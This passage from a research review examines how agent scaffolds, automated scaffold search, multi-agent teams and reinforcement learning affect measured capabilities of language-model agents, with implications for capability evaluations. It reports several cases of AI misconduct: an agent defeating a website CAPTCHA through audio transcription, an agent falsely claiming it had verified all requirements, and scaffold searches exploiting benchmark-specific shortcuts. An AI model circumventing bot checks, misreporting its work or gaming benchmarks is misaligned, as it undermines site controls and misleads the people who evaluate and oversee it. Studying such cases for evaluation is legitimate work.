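*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a much larger effect. GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require a general assistant to search the web, read files and reason in several steps. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each question. The scaffolds were ReAct, one that made the model write a complete plan before it could use any tools, and one that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder of two sets of questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84% with the three-role scaffold and 56% with ReAct, a gap of 28 points.

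The 28-point gap depends on how one counts failed requests. A fault in the connection to Anthropic's service stopped many attempts, mostly in the two scaffolds with planning. Starace left those attempts out. If they count as wrong answers, the gap falls to 14 points. Counting them as wrong penalizes the scaffolds for a fault in someone else's software, but leaving them out may make the scaffolds look better than they are if the fault occurred mainly on difficult questions.

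Some of the gap may also come from the tools, because ReAct had a web browser while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. The two scaffolds with planning had identical tools, so they can be compared more fairly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86% with the written plan and 75% with the three roles. Starace had also switched off the models' built-in reasoning to control the cost. A scaffold that makes a model plan may partly replace that reasoning, in which case the gaps would be smaller in normal use.

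*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a position paper by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), reports even larger gaps. They argue that on long tasks, when models are of similar strength, the choice of scaffold often matters more than the choice of model. Part of their evidence comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many models and scaffolds on the same benchmarks. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in SWE-agent, a scaffold built for repairing code, and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini lost nearly 48 points.

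*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold for that model had reached 62.2%. The simple scaffold had a shell, Python and a file editor, and it stopped after 50 messages. The best scaffolds typically used more computation and had separate prompts, written for this benchmark, for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again.

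The 62.2% comes from a public leaderboard, so nobody held the other conditions constant. The model may also have differed. Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and in its own tests the first solved 33% of the benchmark and the second 49%. If Pimpale and colleagues used the first and the leaderboard entry used the second, the change of model would account for over half of the 29-point gap.

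In one case from mathematics, the stronger scaffold needed no new tools. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang (2025) had a model write a proof, look for errors, correct them and repeat until the proof held up. With this scaffold, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. When the models instead wrote 32 solutions and submitted the best, they scored between 21% and 38%. Six problems is a very small sample, but the comparison is informative because the weaker method also used a lot of computation.

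### Small differences in score, large differences in cost

Other careful comparisons have found very little difference between scaffolds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired a benchmark of long programming tasks, then ran three openly released models on all 642 tasks in three scaffolds. GLM-5.3 scored between 95.6% and 96.6%, and Kimi K3 between 96.0% and 97.7%. Only the third model, Inkling, varied much, from 84.1% to 91.6%. Across all the runs, the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether an agent succeeded, the model 2.7% and the task 32%.

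Two of the three models scored so close to 100% that no scaffold could have added much. The hardest 51 tasks left more room for improvement, but the choice of scaffold still made little difference to these two models. GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 of those tasks in every scaffold, and Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45. Inkling's results varied more, from 21 to 32.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two Chinese models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Depending on the scaffold, Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% to 50% of the tasks and MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% to 46%. With so few tasks, even the eight-point difference may be due to chance. Token use differed far more. Qwen used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in the scaffold Goose and 1.15 million in OpenCode, about 40 times as many. Vats and Golev warn that the scaffolds count tokens differently,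 which may explain part of the ratio. But OpenCode also had about ten times as many turns in which the agent neither changed a file nor ran a new command.

In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a scaffold improves as its developers work on it, using 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. They ran one openly released model on their own server, so that no company could update it during the study, and gave it the same 50 bugs twice in every release. The share of bugs fixed showed no significant upward trend, while token use nearly doubled. Releases with many new features tended to fix more bugs. The changes that most often coincided with a decline were to the code that communicates with the model or manages the length of its prompt.

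The result may understate how well the later releases can perform. Each task had a ten-minute limit, which penalises a scaffold that makes more tool calls, and developers may have designed the newer releases for newer models. But if scaffolds regularly produced large gains on a fixed model, 35 releases of a busy project should have contained at least one lasting improvement.

### Range and headroom

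These results measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. The scaffold range is the difference in score between the best and worst scaffolds in a comparison. Headroom is how much the best possible scaffold would improve on a competent one. Suppose a model fixes 20% of bugs with a scaffold that often crashes, 60% with a plain one that works, and 65% with the best possible one. The range is 45 percentage points, but the headroom above the plain scaffold is only 5.

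Researchers can make the range as large as they like by including worse scaffolds. The range also tends to grow with the number of scaffolds, because scores are noisy and the highest will exceed the lowest even when all the scaffolds are equally good. Headroom is harder to measure because nobody knows what the best possible scaffold looks like. An experiment can only establish a minimum for it, by finding a scaffold that beats a competent one.

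Zhang and colleagues' own experiment shows how much depends on researchers' choice of scaffolds. They ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 bug repairs. The minimal scaffold never retried a failed tool call or checked the model's work, while the full one did both and could return to an earlier state after a mistake. Going from the minimal scaffold to the full one added 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one scaffold changed the score by 2.5 to 5 points. By their calculation, the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models.

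Dan and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with the model explaining about nine times as much variance as the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues picked models that ranked close together and included a deliberately bare scaffold, while Dan and colleagues compared three working scaffolds and included one clearly weaker model. Each ratio depends on the models and scaffolds compared, so neither applies to AI agents in general.

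The 0.3% figure also makes the effect of scaffolds look smaller than it is. Dan and colleagues measured variance across individual attempts, each of which either succeeds or fails, and most of that variance comes from luck and task difficulty. Averaged over the three models, their scaffolds scored 92.2%, 94.3% and 95.2%, and this three-point spread accounts for 0.3% of the variance. Measured the same way, the scaffolds in Zhang and colleagues' experiment would explain only about 0.7%, although the best scaffold beat the worst by ten points on average.

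How much a scaffold adds also depends on the task and on the scaffold it is compared with. Zhang and colleagues cite a leaderboard for the original SWE-bench Pro on which Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. The same model gained nothing from Claude Code in METR's test, which used different tasks and ReAct as the comparison scaffold.

### How a scaffold wastes ability

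Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, read the records of their agents' runs to find out why the same model does well in one scaffold and badly in another. On 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 57% in the scaffold OpenHands but 30% in PI, a minimal scaffold with four tools. GPT-6 Astra solved 49% in OpenHands and 60% in PI. Claude was therefore 8 points ahead of GPT in OpenHands but 30 points behind it in PI.

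Ordinary settings caused much of the lost performance. PI has no default time limit on commands, so if a command never finishes, the agent waits until the whole task runs out of time. This happened at the end of 34 runs across two benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra usually sets its own time limits, which may be why the lean scaffold suits it. OpenHands stops a run when the model keeps repeating the same faulty action. That rule ended 55 runs, only one of which scored above zero. In 48 of the 55, Kimi K3 had repeatedly left out a required part of an edit command.

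An image-editing task shows the mechanism. Kimi K3 had to move some text to the left of a picture, and in both PI and a third scaffold, openJiuwen, it wrote a script that left the image editor waiting for input. In PI, the command hung until the 40-minute deadline, so Kimi had no chance to diagnose the fault. openJiuwen stopped the command after five minutes and reported a timeout. Kimi then worked out that the script lacked a command to quit, found that the editor had already saved the picture, checked it and finished within 11 minutes.

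A large range like this is a warning about careless testing. It doesn't imply that a careful evaluator will see another 27 points next year, because a time limit or a clear error message fixed most of these cases.

### How much remains above a competent scaffold

Experiments that start from a working scaffold give a better idea of headroom. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, began with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold in which the model works through the command line. They added common features one at a time and tested each on ProgramBench, in which an agent has to write a program that behaves like a finished one. The scores, in percentage points, changed as follows:

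| Scaffold | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 42.9 | 45.1 |
| With tools for reading, editing and finding files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| With helper agents for jobs specific to ProgramBench | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| With automatic shortening of the prompt | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| With all the features combined | +7.4 | +6.2 |
| Claude Code instead | +9.5 | +7.6 |

The tools and the specialised helpers would have added 10.5 points for Qwen if their benefits were independent, but all the features together added only 7.4. Some features lowered the score, and the useful ones probably help with some of the same problems. The best scaffold in the comparison scored less than ten points above the minimal one.

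The helpers improved how the agent investigated the original program. In one task, Qwen in the minimal scaffold ran 133 experiments on the program and then wrote a replacement that passed 25% of the tests. With all the features, it ran 43 experiments and passed 68%. In another task, the agent ran only 3 experiments in the minimal scaffold, but ran 45 in the fuller one and wrote a better program. Hu and colleagues selected these examples, and the average gain was much smaller.

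Headroom seems larger when a scaffold can use extra computation to find and correct errors, as the olympiad scaffold did, and as MAKER did when it solved the Towers of Hanoi. Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold also worked, so at least some of the gap between 33% and 62.2% may be real headroom, though finding it took many teams competing on a popular benchmark. For Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Pimpale and colleagues forecast a gap of only 11 points by January 2026, which they thought was probably because far less effort had gone into improving those scores. A small measured gain can therefore mean that few people have tried to increase it.

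### Whether stronger models gain less

Results on bug repair suggest that scaffolds add less as models improve. If that decline were steady, evaluators could worry about scaffold gains less each year. On the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, according to Hu and colleagues, the OpenHands scaffold scored 13.6 points more than mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5.5 points more with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. The newer model had fewer failures left to correct, but that doesn't fully explain the decline, because OpenHands also eliminated a smaller share of them, 16% compared with 29% for the older model.

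Hu and colleagues ran five Qwen models and five DeepSeek models on 300 tasks from the original SWE-bench Pro, using both mini-SWE-agent and the more complex OpenCode. Among the Qwen models, OpenCode's advantage fell from about 6 percentage points (18 tasks) with the weakest to 2.7 (8 tasks) with the strongest. The DeepSeek results were less regular. OpenCode hardly helped the weakest model, DeepSeek-R1. It helped the middle ones more, but gave the strongest an advantage of only 0.6 points.

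The pattern reversed on open-ended work. Hu and colleagues ran the same ten models on 70 tasks from ProgramBench and 54 from GitTaskBench, where an agent has to work out how to use an existing code project to do a job. The weaker models gained little from OpenCode, and only the stronger ones consistently did better with it. Hu and colleagues conclude that complex scaffolds compensate for weak models on routine repairs and amplify strong ones on complex work. They tested only two scaffolds, on fairly small samples, with the models' reasoning mode switched off.

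The arithmetic of retries predicts part of this pattern. On a long task, a few checked retries do little for an agent that often fails at single steps, and an agent that hardly ever fails has little left to gain. So for a task of fixed difficulty, the gain from retries starts small, rises, and then falls as the model improves. For a harder task, the model must be stronger before the gain peaks.

This doesn't explain why OpenCode helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro so little on bug repair, since the model still failed about two-thirds of the tasks in both scaffolds. Hu and colleagues suggest that companies may have trained recent models on this popular kind of task. A model that has learned to find the fault, write a test and check the correction no longer needs a scaffold to impose those steps, so post-training may eliminate some of the gains from scaffolds.

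Starace predicted before the experiment that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but found this only on the easier questions. On those questions, the range in scores across scaffolds was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of three Anthropic models, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the ranges were 26, 22 and 28. These figures exclude attempts that the connection fault stopped, and they partly reflect the scaffolds' different tools. But they fit the idea that strong models benefit from a good scaffold again when tasks are harder.

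The scores in Li and colleagues' study allow another check. They ran five models in the same four scaffolds on TUA-Bench, which covers general work in a terminal, as well as on the more difficult Terminal-Bench 4:

| Model | TUA-Bench, lowest to highest score | Terminal-Bench 4, lowest to highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 58–65% | 30–57% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61–66% | 49–60% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54–63% | 32–43% |
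| Kimi K3 | 51–64% | 11–29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52–63% | 3–10% |

On TUA-Bench, scores vary least between scaffolds for the two models that do best on Terminal-Bench 4, the harder benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 4 itself, Claude Opus 5's scores vary most, and those of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which fails nearly every task, vary least. GPT-6 Astra's scores vary much less there than Claude's, so a model's strength is only part of the explanation. Li and colleagues think its habits matter more, such as whether it sets time limits on its own commands. Each task was run only once, so chance alone could produce ranges of several points, and only the widest ranges deserve much weight.

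The important tasks in testing a dangerous capability are usually ones that the best models can only just begin to do. The evidence gives little reason to expect scaffold gains on those tasks to fade as models improve.

### What a scaffold cannot supply

A very small change in the scaffold sometimes brings out an ability the model already has. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to get past a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to block automated visitors. In three scaffolds, it stopped and asked the user to complete the test. Two of them ended the run there, but the third, openJiuwen, sent a standard message telling the model to continue with the original task. After the second such message, the model installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the test and passed. The messages kept the model working but gave it no information about speech recognition.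 An evaluator using either of the other two scaffolds would have recorded a failure.

Such messages rarely made a difference, though. GPT-6 Astra received them on 9 of the 120 tasks in TUA-Bench, and this was the only one where they led to a better result than in both other scaffolds.

Scaffolds did much less to improve a model's judgement of its own work. Li and colleagues found that Kimi K3 failed 45 tasks on Terminal-Bench 4 in openJiuwen, and in 35 of them it finished by reporting that it had verified every requirement. To address this problem, the scaffold has a prompt that asks the model to check all the requirements again before it finishes. Kimi received that prompt on 54 of the 63 tasks, but the prompt did not decide the outcome in any of the matched runs that Li and colleagues read closely.

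In one task, Kimi had to design the circuitry of a small games console so that its picture matched a reference exactly. It had no copy of the reference, so it wrote its own simulation to compare against. When some differences remained, it compared frame 60 of the simulation with frame 40 of the console's output, got a perfect match and reported success. The scaffold asked it to check again, and it spent seven more turns repeating the same faulty comparison. The grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440. In another scaffold, Kimi removed the defect and passed every test. Asking for another check did not help when the model chose the wrong thing to check. A scaffold could have run a better test if a person or another AI system had written one.

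## Scaffolds designed by AI, and large teams of agents

AI systems can now write the prompts, tools and tests in a scaffold themselves. A coding agent is a program, so if it becomes a better programmer by rewriting its scaffold, it may also do the next rewrite better, without any change to the model's weights. If these gains built on one another for long, a test of the model with today's scaffold would be a poor guide to what it could do a few months later.

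### An agent that rewrites its own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tried this with a coding agent. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin version tests each change on a benchmark instead. It started with an agent that had one tool for shell commands and another for files, and went through this loop 80 times:

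1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but almost any agent has some chance.
2. A language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one improvement, such as a more precise editing tool.
3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising children attempt another 140.
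5. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

On SWE-bench Verified, the first agent solved 20% of the tasks and the best later one solved 50%, both using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% with OpenAI's o3-mini. Most of the useful changes were ordinary. The first agent could only view or replace whole files, while later ones could view a few lines and replace a single passage. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

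Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which mattered. Their Polyglot scores here come from a small subset of the exercises:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39% | 28% |
| System always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30% |
| System keeps only the latest agent | 23% | 14% |

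The archive mattered because two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their parents. Similarly, the digital organisms sometimes lost fitness just before they evolved EQU.

The evidence that the search speeds itself up is weaker. When the unimproved first agent made all the edits, the search still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. The other 11 points may come from better agents making better edits, but the full run also cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 with the fixed editor. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that the method also assumes the benchmark and self-improvement require the same skills. That is plausible for programming, but a scaffold that gets better at planning holidays doesn't get better at rewriting itself as a result.

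The final score is also less impressive than the gain. The same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified in Anthropic's own tests. The two figures are based on different numbers of tasks, but two weeks of automatic search seems to have brought a poor scaffold up to the level of a competent one. Most of the 30 points were therefore range, in the sense used above, rather than headroom.

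Results with other models fit this explanation. The scaffold from the SWE-bench run raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19% to 59.5% and o3-mini's from 23% to 33%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had started slightly below its weaker predecessor, so the original scaffold was probably limiting both Claude models. The scaffold from the Polyglot run barely helped the Claude models, which went from 32.0% to 33.3% and from 35.6% to 36.8%. They had already done fairly well on Polyglot with the original scaffold.

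### Better searches, smaller gains

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses a similar loop for a different purpose, which is to improve a program that solves one particular problem. Its language models propose changes to the program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and a database keeps promising versions for further changes. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the standard recursive method needs 49. The loop mainly improves the solution and leaves the search system much the same, so AlphaEvolve is weak evidence that scaffolds can improve themselves. It does show how far extra computation can take a fixed model when a computer can score every attempt.

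*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to scaffolds and gave the search much more information. The paper estimates that AlphaEvolve's models receive about 22,000 tokens of feedback for each evaluation. In Meta-Harness, a coding agent can look through up to 10 million tokens, including the code, scores and complete run records of every earlier candidate. In a text-classification test, the best scaffold found with the full records scored 56.7%, against 41.3% when the agent saw only the earlier code and scores.

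The gains were smaller where people had already built good scaffolds. On TerminalBench-2, a benchmark of difficult command-line tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.4% with the new scaffold and 74.7% with the better of the two hand-built scaffolds that the search started from. Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks for the search and the test, so some of that small difference may come from fitting the scaffold to the benchmark. They think this kind of search became practical only with the better coding agents of early 2026. If so, automatic scaffold search has its own threshold, since models must program well enough to improve the software around them.

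### Retries and shortcuts

A scaffold search runs the same tasks many times, so it should at least beat simply trying each task repeatedly. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on Terminal-Bench 2.1, giving each a budget of five rounds and averaging the results over three models. Without tests to check the answers, the original scaffold scored 68.2%. Making five attempts and letting the model choose one raised this to 72.3%, while a scaffold search lowered it to 67.4%.

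On a single attempt, the scaffold found by the search solved 69.7% of the tasks, only two points more than the original scaffold. The search reached 79.0% when counting the best of five attempts, but five attempts in the original scaffold solved 82.0% when tests were used to pick out correct answers. Most of the search's benefit therefore came from trying more often. The search did better on long, unfamiliar games, which give detailed feedback along the way. On the game benchmark ARC-AGI-3, adapting the scaffold to each game beat repeated refinement in a fixed scaffold by 80%.

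*TTHE* (2026) reports another case in which retries were a poor substitute for search. On BIRD, a benchmark of questions about databases, a search raised accuracy from 12% to 50%, while voting among repeated answers reached 16%. Voting had little chance of success because so few of the initial answers were correct. The 50% comes from the best of several search settings, and the others reached between 38% and 46%.

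Searches can also find shortcuts that work only on a particular benchmark. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined 21 searches that had produced significant gains. They disabled the shortcuts they could identify and gave the original scaffold as much computation as the new one used. On average, shortcuts explained 54% of the gain and extra computation 14%. That leaves at most 32% for better design, because some shortcuts may have escaped detection.

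In the most extreme case, Claude Opus 4.8 designed a scaffold for a Qwen model with only 0.8 billion weights. The benchmark was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The scaffold grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and came to include a list of likely locations for 47 kinds of object. It solved every task in the search set without calling the Qwen model, so that model's ability did not limit the result.

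A scaffold can pass on some of the competence of the model that wrote it to the model working inside it, and the resulting gain should not count as a fixed-model gain. *HarnessTTT* (2026) found that, for the same number of runs, training the model that writes the scaffold produced better results sooner than training the model that works inside it. An evaluator who wants to know what an openly released model could do next year should therefore consider which stronger models might write its scaffolds by then.

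The gains on bug repair in Ding and colleagues' study were more convincing. One Qwen model gained 33 points on SWE-bench Verified, and shortcuts and extra computation accounted for only 6% of that gain. But two other models with no detected shortcuts did worse than before on tasks outside the search set. Opus 4.8 gained nothing on the benchmark when it revised its own scaffold.

### Why the searches level off

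A change to a scaffold can make an agent fail tasks it used to solve. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting change in score as (1 − *p*)*r* − *pq*, where *p* is the share of tasks the agent already solves, *r* is the share of its failures that the change repairs, and *q* is the share of its successes that the change breaks.

Suppose a change repairs 20% of failures and breaks 3% of successes. An agent that solves half its tasks gains 8.5 points, while one that solves 90% loses 0.7 points. Searches therefore slow down on a given benchmark as the agent improves, even if the quality of their proposals stays the same, because the agent has fewer failures left to repair and more successes that a change could break.

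Xia and colleagues observed this when they ran Meta-Harness on one set of programming tasks and tested the resulting scaffold on another. It gained 12.7 points on tasks that had previously failed but lost 16.8 on tasks that had previously succeeded, so the score fell by about 4 points. Their own method intervenes only when it detects a particular situation, such as an agent about to finish without checking the requirements. It gained 13.0 points and lost 9.7. Across twelve combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, their method raised scores by 1.1 to 7.9 points.

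The formula explains a slowdown near 100%, but searches also level off at much lower scores. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied travel planning, where an agent has to find flights, hotels and attractions and combine them into a plan. They distinguished process failures, such as repeating the same search until the step limit, from poor plans. With a scaffold found by automatic search, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights delivered a plan on 90% of new tasks, up from 55%, and its average score rose from 0.16 to 0.30 out of 1.

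Most of the improvement came from the model delivering a plan more often. On tasks where it delivered one both with and without the improved scaffold, the scores differed by only 0.02. Since an undelivered plan scores zero, the overall score equals the delivery rate times the average score of the delivered plans. A scaffold that only helps the model finish can't raise the overall score above that average. Three weaker models, whose finished plans scored between 0.13 and 0.17, gained nothing measurable from the search.

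Tian and colleagues attribute this apparent limit of the base model to their search. The model that proposed changes received plenty of information about process failures but no summary of what was wrong with the poor plans. A first attempt to supply the missing information to another model's search brought no clear gain. This is too little evidence to tell whether the limit came from the information or the models.

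Running the loop for longer doesn't seem to help. *StudyBench* (2026) tested a method called ACE, in which a model builds up written advice for itself. In three runs, nearly all the improvement came in the first 8.5 hours of chip time, and the remaining 54 hours added nothing. In *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), a search raised the score on classifying Chinese criminal cases from 13.5% to 50.0% and then stalled. Training the weights raised the score to 70.1%, but that figure could be inflated because the training apparently scored trial programs on the test cases.

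The fixed model limits these searches because it has to do the tasks and, in a system that improves itself, also diagnose its own failures. Better tools help it edit code but do little to correct a mistaken diagnosis, as with Kimi K3's games console. This may be why none of these systems has shown gains that keep accelerating.

### When more agents help

A scaffold can also give the work to a team of agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. In the simplest team, agents worked separately and the system combined their answers. In a centralised team, a coordinator assigned and checked the work. Decentralised agents exchanged messages directly, and hybrid teams had both a coordinator and direct messages. Prompts, tools and total computation were the same throughout.

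The best result was on financial analysis, where a centralised team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent in relative terms. An analyst's question often splits into parts that agents can research separately. On a planning game in which each step depends on the previous ones, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The statistical model behind that threshold explains only 37% of the variation in performance, so 45% is a rough guide.

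Checking greatly reduced the spread of errors. By Kim and colleagues' measure, teams of separate agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams with a coordinator.

Because the total computation was fixed, each member of a team had less of it than a single agent would have. The experiment tests whether dividing the work is efficient, but someone who badly wants a result can give every agent as much computation as a single agent would get. Total computation then rises quickly. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight, but total use kept rising as the teams grew.

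### Two mathematical proofs

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years for one agent running continuously.

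Two months later, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The result means that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, an ordinary computer doesn't need exponentially more reads of the data than a quantum computer. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the company's research system found the proof on the third day of a run. The system used an Anthropic model that was not publicly available.

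Both results are far beyond what the systems in the controlled studies achieved, but it is hard to tell which layer deserves the credit:

| | Navier–Stokes | Aaronson–Ambainis |
|---|---|---|
| Model | From OpenAI | From Anthropic, not public |
| Scaffold | A team of about 10,000 agents | Physical Superintelligence's research system |
| Computation | 88 hours, about 880,000 agent-hours | Proof found on the third day |
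| Test of the model's contribution | An older model in the same team | A public model in the same system |
| Test of the scaffold's contribution | A few agents with the same total number of tokens | The same model in an ordinary coding scaffold, with the same number of tokens |
| Test of the computation's contribution | The same team with a tenth of the tokens | The same system with a tenth of the tokens |

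For Navier–Stokes, a fair comparison would also have to give every system the same starting information, because a good hint can make an otherwise hopeless search feasible. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its central idea after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

Buckmaster and Alpöge's later work suggests that a huge team of agents isn't always necessary. In November, they released a proof that infinite speeds can arise even without an outside force, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). They had a great deal of help from AI, but they could supply direction and judgement that a team of agents would have to supply for itself.

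The Aaronson–Ambainis proof is the cleaner case in one respect, because the company that built the research system did not develop the model. If the company ran the weights as Anthropic supplied them, anything its system added was a fixed-model gain. That gain could be anything from almost nothing to the whole result, since the model might have found the proof with Claude Code instead.

A single success is also weak evidence of how likely success was. To measure that, researchers would have to repeat the comparisons on a set of unsolved problems, or use models that were trained before the proofs appeared and have no web access. Mathematics is well suited to large numbers of attempts because software can check a formal proof almost perfectly. If each of 10,000 agents had an independent one-in-5,000 chance of finding a proof, at least one would succeed about 86% of the time. An evaluator who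 ran the same model 100 times would probably see no successes.

Runs of this size are likely to become easier to carry out. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated how many AI agents the world's stock of AI chips could run. That number grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, doubling about every five and a half months, largely because of newer chips. Epoch expects the growth to slow. If it continued at this rate for another year, the share of the world's capacity that runs 10,000 agents today would run 46,000 with the same model.

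## Whether the base model limits what later training can add

Post-training changes a model's weights, whereas agents that rewrite their scaffolds or work in large teams do not. Post-training can make a weak agent much more capable, as when it raised GPT-4's success rate on METR's tasks from 5% to 30%. According to the fourth premise, the base model limits these gains too. If so, evaluators could estimate how dangerous a downloadable model might become after others retrain it.

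A base model could limit later training in at least three ways. It could impose a hard ceiling, a level of performance that no amount of post-training can exceed. Evaluators could then rule some abilities out for as long as the base stays the same. There could instead be a threshold, a minimum competence the base needs before training can start to work, which would let evaluators rule out only abilities that the model is nowhere near. Or the base could affect only speed, so that a worse base needs more training to reach the same level as a better one. That would only give evaluators more time.

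### Counting the best of many attempts

Researchers usually approach the question through pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is right. For independent attempts it equals 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, the same as for retries with a perfect checker. To estimate it, researchers draw *n* answers from the model, count the *c* correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of *k* answers would include a correct one:

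pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If two out of ten answers are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. A benchmark score is the average over the benchmark's problems.

A single attempt is not enough to show what a base model can already do. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will usually fail on one try, so it is hard to distinguish from a model that never solves it. Reinforcement learning might raise that 2% to 80% by making a rare line of reasoning common, without adding a new one. If the base model also finds the solution within a few hundred attempts, the ability was in some sense already there. Comparing the base and trained models at large *k*, where each gets many attempts per problem, therefore tests whether training does more than reduce the number of attempts needed.

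The trained model can score higher than the base model when each gets one attempt per problem, but lower when each gets many. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves eight of them 60% of the time and the other two never. With one attempt per problem, training raises the average score from 5% to 48%. With 32 attempts, both models solve about 80% of the problems. With 256, the base model solves practically all of them, while the trained model remains at 80%.

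### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion to versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. On six benchmarks, ranging from school problems to competition questions, the trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the largest base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. Results were similar for programming problems and questions about diagrams, though the starting models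 in those comparisons already had some post-training.

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model themselves and followed it over time. These are its scores on problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
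| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's single-attempt score on new problems, but by the end the model could no longer solve about 43 of the 821 problems within 256 attempts. This was partly because its answers had become more alike. When the researchers made a trained model's sampling more random, its pass@*k* improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

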